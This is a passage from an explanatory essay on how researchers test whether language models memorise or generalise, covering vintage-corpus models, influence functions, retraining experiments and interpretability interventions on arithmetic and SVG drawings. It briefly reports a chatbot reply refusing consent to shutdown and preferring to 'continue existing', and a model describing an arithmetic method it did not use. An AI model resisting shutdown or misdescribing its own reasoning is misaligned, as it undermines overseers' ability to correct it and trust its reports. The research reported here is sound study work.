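Other projects test whether a model can arrive at scientific ideas that came after its training data. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes training GPT-1900, a model based on text from before 1900, to reason about results that the physics of that time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. In *The Einstein Test* (2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues propose a formal version of this test, in which a committee secretly picks a historical breakthrough and a system gets only the knowledge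 that existed before it.

In all these tests, it is hard to keep later text out of the training data. Old books can have modern introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus, but their model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, so the developer also built a stricter version. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of a leak.

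A failure by such a model is also hard to interpret, because the old text differs from the web in quality as well as date. Computer transcriptions of old print contain many errors. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw computer transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70 per cent.

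### What small models can predict about large ones

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the systems people use, and their tasks are artificial. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that larger models use many more mechanisms to solve much harder tasks. Their network also trained on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text only a few times. Wang and colleagues argue that a solid understanding of an abstract case is worth more than a realistic claim based on uncontrolled data.

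The objection is much stronger against the failures than against the successes. A success in a small model shows that ordinary training can produce a general rule, and a larger model with more varied data has at least as much opportunity to learn one. A failure, though, may disappear with a larger model or better data. On several of Wen and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 followed the shallow pattern throughout its training, while the 32-billion-parameter version often did the calculation, so the smaller model would have been a poor guide to the larger one. The systems that solved First Proof's unpublished research problems in October 2026 clearly did not have the limits of a network that cannot combine two operations on letters.

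Even the successes cannot show how often a large model uses a general rule when a memorised answer is also available. To find that out for ordinary text, researchers have to train a realistic model again with some of the text removed.

### Retraining with and without an example

Counterfactual memorisation measures the effect of one training example by comparing models trained with it to models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random part of the data. Every example was therefore left out of some models' training data, so the same 400 models could be used to score every example.

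The cost of training depends on the size of the model. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model with 340 million parameters for about $80 in total. At that price, 400 models would cost $32,000. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on about 40 billion tokens, needed 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4.9 trillion tokens takes about 1,200 times as much computation as training GPT-1905. Wen and colleagues said they only continued the training of an existing model because of the expense of such a run. Influence functions are a cheaper substitute because they estimate the effect of a document without retraining the model.

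Removing one example at a time is also the wrong experiment for a drawing, because a model trained without one of fifty TikZ animals can still learn from the other forty-nine. An experimenter would have to remove all similar drawings from the training data at once to find out whether GPT-4 needed them to draw its unicorn.

### A retraining test for the unicorn

The experimenter could train matched models on three versions of the same corpus. All three would keep ordinary text about unicorns and horses, so that every model could learn what the animals look like. To keep the amount of drawing code equal, she would replace each drawing she removed with code of the same length that draws something else.

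| Corpus | Animals in TikZ | Animals in SVG and other code | Other TikZ drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without TikZ animals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without coded animals | No | No | Yes |

If models can only adapt existing TikZ animals, they should draw well only after training on the complete corpus. If they can translate animals from other formats, they should also draw well after training on the corpus without TikZ animals, but fail after training on the last corpus. If they can compose animals from descriptions and simple shapes, they should draw well after training on any of the three. A stricter version would also remove drawings of people, because people also have heads and legs.

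Filtering would be the hardest part. A search for animal names would find samcarter's ducks but miss an unlabelled animal drawn with ovals, so the experimenter should also turn the code into pictures and have an image-recognition program look for animals. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a model learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up 0.015 per cent of the data. In a collection of two million drawings, the size of DaTikZ-V4, that share would be about 300 missed animals. The figure may not carry over from letters to drawings, but it shows how thorough the filter has to be. The experimenter could test the filter by hiding animals in the collection and checking whether it finds them, as with a corpus search.

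Each model would then draw 40 animals and 40 other objects, such as lamps and bicycles, 25 times each. People who did not know which model had made a drawing would judge whether they could recognise it. The other objects are a control, because removing the animals might damage a model's drawing in general. Suppose these were the shares of recognisable drawings:

| | Animals | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
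| Complete corpus | 62% | 58% |
| Without coded animals | 51% | 57% |

In this invented case, scores for animals fall by 11 points and scores for other objects by 1, so the missing examples account for about 10 points of the loss for animals. Near neighbours help here, but the models can draw most animals without them. If the score for animals fell to 5 per cent instead, we would conclude that the drawings depended on near neighbours.

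With 1,000 animal drawings from each model, random sampling would usually shift the difference between two models by only about 2 points. Differences between training runs could be much larger, so the experimenter should train several models on each corpus from different random starting weights. She should also test each model at several stages of training because of the swings Wen and colleagues found.

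The researcher should also include the horn test, in which the model adds a horn to an animal drawn in code, with the shapes moved to random positions and no labels in the code. A model trained without any animals drawn in code has never seen where a head goes in a drawing. If it still puts the horn on the head, it must have combined what it learned from text with what it learned about coordinates from other drawings.

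The models would have to be large enough to draw recognisable animals after training on the complete corpus. Otherwise, all the scores would be close to zero and the comparison would show nothing. Training five models on each of the three corpora would take fifteen runs, which is affordable for models with a few billion parameters but not for models the size of a leading system. She could save money by training mainly on code and descriptions of objects, but the models would then be less like GPT-4.

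If a model trained without any code for drawing animals produced a recognisable unicorn, that would be much stronger evidence of composition than GPT-4's drawing, because researchers would not have to guess whether the training data contained similar examples. It would be only indirect evidence about GPT-4. It could show that a model can learn to draw a unicorn without such examples, but GPT-4 may still have used them if they were in its training data.

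## Tracing an answer through training influence and internal computation

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Researchers use it to rank documents by their effect on an answer, including documents that a verbatim search would miss because they share no wording with the answer. They can also examine the network's internal computation as it produces an answer and change part of it. Both methods require the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI can use them on GPT-4.

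### How an influence function works

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists, for every weight in the network, how much the quantity changes when that weight rises slightly. The influence of a training document x on an answer is

$$I(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

θ is the trained weights, f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer, and L is the model's error on the document. The formula is easiest to read from the right. With the minus sign, ∇L gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H is the curvature matrix, which describes how steeply the average error over the whole corpus rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where that error rises steeply. ∇f then converts the remaining movement into a change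 in the log-probability of the answer. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a model has one weight θ, always predicts θ, and trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with an error of ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the average, 5. To estimate the effect of removing the 9, we take the gradient of its error at θ = 5, which is 5 − 9 = −4, divide by the curvature, 1, and multiply by one third because there are three examples. This predicts that θ would fall by 1.33. It would actually fall by 2, to 3, the average of 2 and 4. With 1,000 examples, the same estimate would be off by a tenth of a per cent.

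The method is harder to apply to language models because a full curvature matrix for 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues made it work for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They treated the layers as independent and built each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices.

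They also counted only the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and left out the attention layers, which move information between positions. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this omission in a very small model, where the accuracy score of the estimates fell from 0.612 to 0.523.

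Other limitations are more serious. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier. It models small changes around the final weights, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new mechanism. They also left out the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they could search only a fraction of the corpus. Finally, the formula scores one document at a time, so it can miss the combined influence of many similar documents, just as retraining without one of many TikZ animals can.

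Even so, the rankings show a clear difference between small and large models. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but had little to do with the subject. One was about a coalition government in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage shared few words with the reply and came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

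### Documents that show a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematics problems. It studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

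Ranking a whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens). For each question, they looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
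| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

The slope questions give the best idea of what the models used instead. The slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

Documents that explained this calculation in formulas or code were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. It contains no particular numbers, so a model cannot copy the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) from it. The model has to put the coordinates into the formula to get 9/3 = 3.

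A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such link, as we would expect if each fact depends on its own sources. Similar wording could also have caused the link between slope questions, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Most of these had no link, although the layout of the written steps explained some of the original link.

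The main weakness is the small size of the sample. Suppose the full corpus had a trillion tokens, so that the sample contained one token in 400. A worked problem that occurred ten times in the corpus would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of being in the sample. A famous fact may occur thousands of times, and would then probably be in the sample. The table would therefore look much the same even if the models had recalled every answer.

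Ruis and colleagues reply that answers were available. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but outside the top 500 documents. This is good evidence against recall for those sums. For the slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, so a low count there is much weaker evidence. The evidence for slopes comes mainly from the documents that did rank highly.

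For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the influence on reasoning than on factual answers. This goes against the general picture, in which reasoning draws on many documents and factual answers draw on a few. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the result could be noise, or that a model needs to see a fact in many places to memorise it.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

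Ruis and colleagues could not retrain their models without the documents they had found. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on small models in *Under the Influence*. They removed from a corpus every sentence that their filters linked to a given grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the model trained on the full corpus preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had probably learned this preference from the removed sentences, and a good influence function should rank those sentences highly.

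The results varied widely. English speakers prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", and up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences for this pattern contained it. For "himself" and "herself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent with one corpus and 26 per cent with Wikipedia, where two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France.

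This weakens the factual half of Ruis and colleagues' comparison. When the answer to a factual question was missing from the top 500 documents, the model may still have learned it from a document that the influence function ranked too low. A document could also rank highly for a slope question just because it mentions slopes, though the control questions make this less likely to be the full explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages may not apply to Command R, because their models were much smaller and each was trained only once.

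Retraining has also shown that influence functions can find the origin of a mechanism inside a network. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced the answer in the formula with the behaviour of an induction head, a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the training set, delayed the appearance of these heads. Repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Leaving out or repeating random samples had no such effect.

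Highly repetitive text, much of it LaTeX and XML code, had the most influence on the formation of the attention heads. TikZ drawings are LaTeX code and often repeat nearly the same command many times, so they may have helped GPT-4 learn to continue patterns in general, regardless of what it learned from them about animals. The heads still formed without the most influential samples, which suggests that no small group of documents was essential.

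Other experiments support the idea that models learn procedures they can use elsewhere. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they were trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before they saw ordinary text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of procedural data improved particular skills. Such data contains no facts or worked answers that a model could later recite. Influence scores for a later stage of training also support the idea. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), difficult programming examples were among the most influential for mathematical reasoning.

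### Replacing Texas with California

Influence scores link an answer to documents, but they do not show how the network produces it. Researchers study this by changing something inside the network and observing the effect. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, patterns of activity that appear when the text involves a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

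*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this approach to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer by finding the state and then its capital, or by using a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin memorised from a similar sentence.

The researchers first traced which features affected which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

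In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the intermediate concept. They recorded the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, a city in that state. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the answer had depended only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features would not have produced California's capital.

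The intervention shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate step, even if the corpus contains the exact sentence about Dallas and Austin. This method is therefore useful when a search of the training data cannot settle whether the model memorised an answer. The model still relies on memory for the two facts, and it generalises by combining them. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

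The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The Dallas example therefore shows that a language model can reason in two steps without writing the steps down, but not how often it does so.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

The small network trained on modular addition used one method for every sum, but large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find which parts of the network affected the answer to a problem such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced one part's activity with activity recorded from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and checked whether the answer changed.

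Most of the calculation depended on about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of the last 16 layers. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Such rules can combine to give an exact result. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is made more likely by all three.

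To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. In Pythia, another of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers. The case against memorised answers is strong, because the neurons respond to whole groups of problems, and the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation are far fewer than the roughly 500,000 subtractions with numbers and results from 0 to 1,000. But a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with eight-digit numbers, so we would expect this kind of generalisation to have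 a limited range. The study also covers only models that read several digits as one token, which makes column-by-column addition harder to learn.

Claude 3.5 Haiku combined narrow rules in a similar way. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one route that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model generated a description of the school method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

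The rule for 6 and 9 is a small, memorised piece of an addition table, but the model could also use it in texts that do not look like sums. The rule was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific papers. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

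### Eyes and smiles in SVG, ASCII art and prose

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes the experiment closest to the unicorn drawing. The researchers had Claude produce smiling faces as SVG code and as ASCII art, removed all comments and labels, and gave the faces to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same feature was active on the eyes in the code, the eyes in the ASCII art, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. In the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found shared features for mouths and noses too. They present these results as preliminary.

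The features responded to context, not just to certain characters. In SVG, a circle activated the eye feature only if it came after a larger circle that could be a face. Changing its colour or size usually made little difference. In a drawing of a dog, a mouth feature was active on the curve for the mouth but not on a similar curve for the tail.

To test whether such features also affect drawing, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiling face and asked for a picture in a similar style. The mouth is a curve that starts at (30, 60), ends at (70, 60) and bends towards (50, 80). Vertical coordinates increase downwards in SVG, so the middle of the mouth is lower than its ends, which makes a smile. Changing the 80 to 60 would make the mouth a straight line, and changing it to 40 would make the face frown.

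Without any intervention, the model drew another smiling face. The researchers then suppressed a feature they had found using ordinary sentences about smiling. As they pushed it further below its normal level, the mouth straightened and then turned into a frown. The same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Strengthening a feature for cats added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and strengthening one for wrinkles added wrinkles. The researchers also report turning faces into unicorns.

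These results count against pure copying of code. The word "smile" and the coordinates of a curve have no characters in common, and a smile in ASCII art differs from both. If the model only continued stored strings, we would not expect it to use one internal pattern for all three, and changing that pattern would not bend the mouth in two formats. The model must have linked the concept to the shapes that represent it.

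The case against adaptation is weaker. Many SVG files on the web have labelled parts, so a model could have learned which code usually goes with "cat". Strengthening the cat feature might then make the model retrieve a familiar set of ears and fit them onto the face. The new drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the example, so the model did more than paste in a finished cat. But nobody compared the ears with those in the training data.

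Nobody has published this experiment for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Haiku was released in October 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and by then the web had two or three more years of drawings and research. The results from these models make it more plausible that a language model could draw a unicorn using concepts of its parts, but they cannot show that GPT-4 did so in 2022.

### Separating recall from other abilities in the weights

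Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that a model uses mainly for recall, rather than examining one answer. They used the same kind of curvature matrix as influence functions, estimated from about 20 million tokens of text. Their method relies on the fact that different memorised passages depend on different weights. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to certain weights causes a large error on that passage, but these effects mostly disappear when averaged across many passages.

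In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 memorised passages, each passage has a curvature of 100 along its own direction in the weights and zero along the other passages' directions. The average curvature along each of these directions is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. If a general skill gives every passage a curvature of 2 along one shared direction, the average along that direction is 2. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove mostly recall.

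Merullo and colleagues first tested this on an image classifier. They gave a tenth of its training pictures random labels, which the network could only memorise. Before they edited the weights, the network gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of those pictures and the correct one for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the correct one for 66.5 per cent. The edit had removed stored answers and left a more general ability to recognise pictures.

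In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the same kind of edit affected recitation, arithmetic and logic as described earlier. The scores for factual questions lie between those extremes.

| Task | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
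| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still find answers to factual questions in a text it was given, but it could no longer recall some of the facts it had memorised. The loss was greatest for rarer types of fact. Its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while its score on naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest why arithmetic could suffer even if the model had not memorised whole sums. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is useful for very few texts, so the edit would tend to remove such rules too. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than recall.

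This method compares whole types of task and cannot label a single output. A related study of image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), found that the curvature at an individual training picture did not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data. If a model could no longer draw a unicorn after such an edit, it might have lost a memorised drawing, or only the precise arithmetic it needed to place the shapes.

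### General mechanisms that work only near the training data

A mechanism can look like a general rule and still work only on cases close to those in training. For example, the network that learned to chain invented facts had a real two-step procedure, but someone who examined it only on facts it had already seen in chains could easily have overestimated how widely the procedure applied.

Large models show signs of similar limits. Grosse and colleagues found that a document's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order to the prompt and answer. A document stating that Paris is the capital of France might therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is". In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate a replacement concept more strongly when it was a place other than an American state. They suggest that such places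 fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Anthropic's drawing features had limits too. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code, the eye feature was no longer active. This is weak evidence of a limit, since a language model reads from left to right and had no information yet that a face would follow. In SVG, later shapes also cover earlier ones, so a filled face would have hidden the eyes. A better example is a dog drawn by a person, whose nose came before its eyes in the code. No nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes.

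The objection is therefore right that finding a general mechanism does not show how far it extends, but a limited range would not mean that the model is merely recalling answers. When an intervention that replaces Texas with California changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the model is combining facts, even if it can do so only for American states. Researchers can measure a mechanism's range by repeating the intervention on cases further and further from the training data.

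For drawings, the researchers could combine this with the horn test. They would take an open model that can draw, find its feature for heads, and give it code for animal drawings with the shapes in random positions and the lines in an unusual but valid order. If the head feature is active on the right shape and the model puts the horn there, the model's concept of a head works in that unfamiliar case. If the feature is active on the right shape but the horn is in the wrong place, the model has probably recognised the head but miscalculated the coordinates. If the horn is correct without the feature, the model may be using a simpler rule, such as placing horns on the highest shape. To confirm the first result, they could activate the head feature on the tail instead and see whether the horn moves there.
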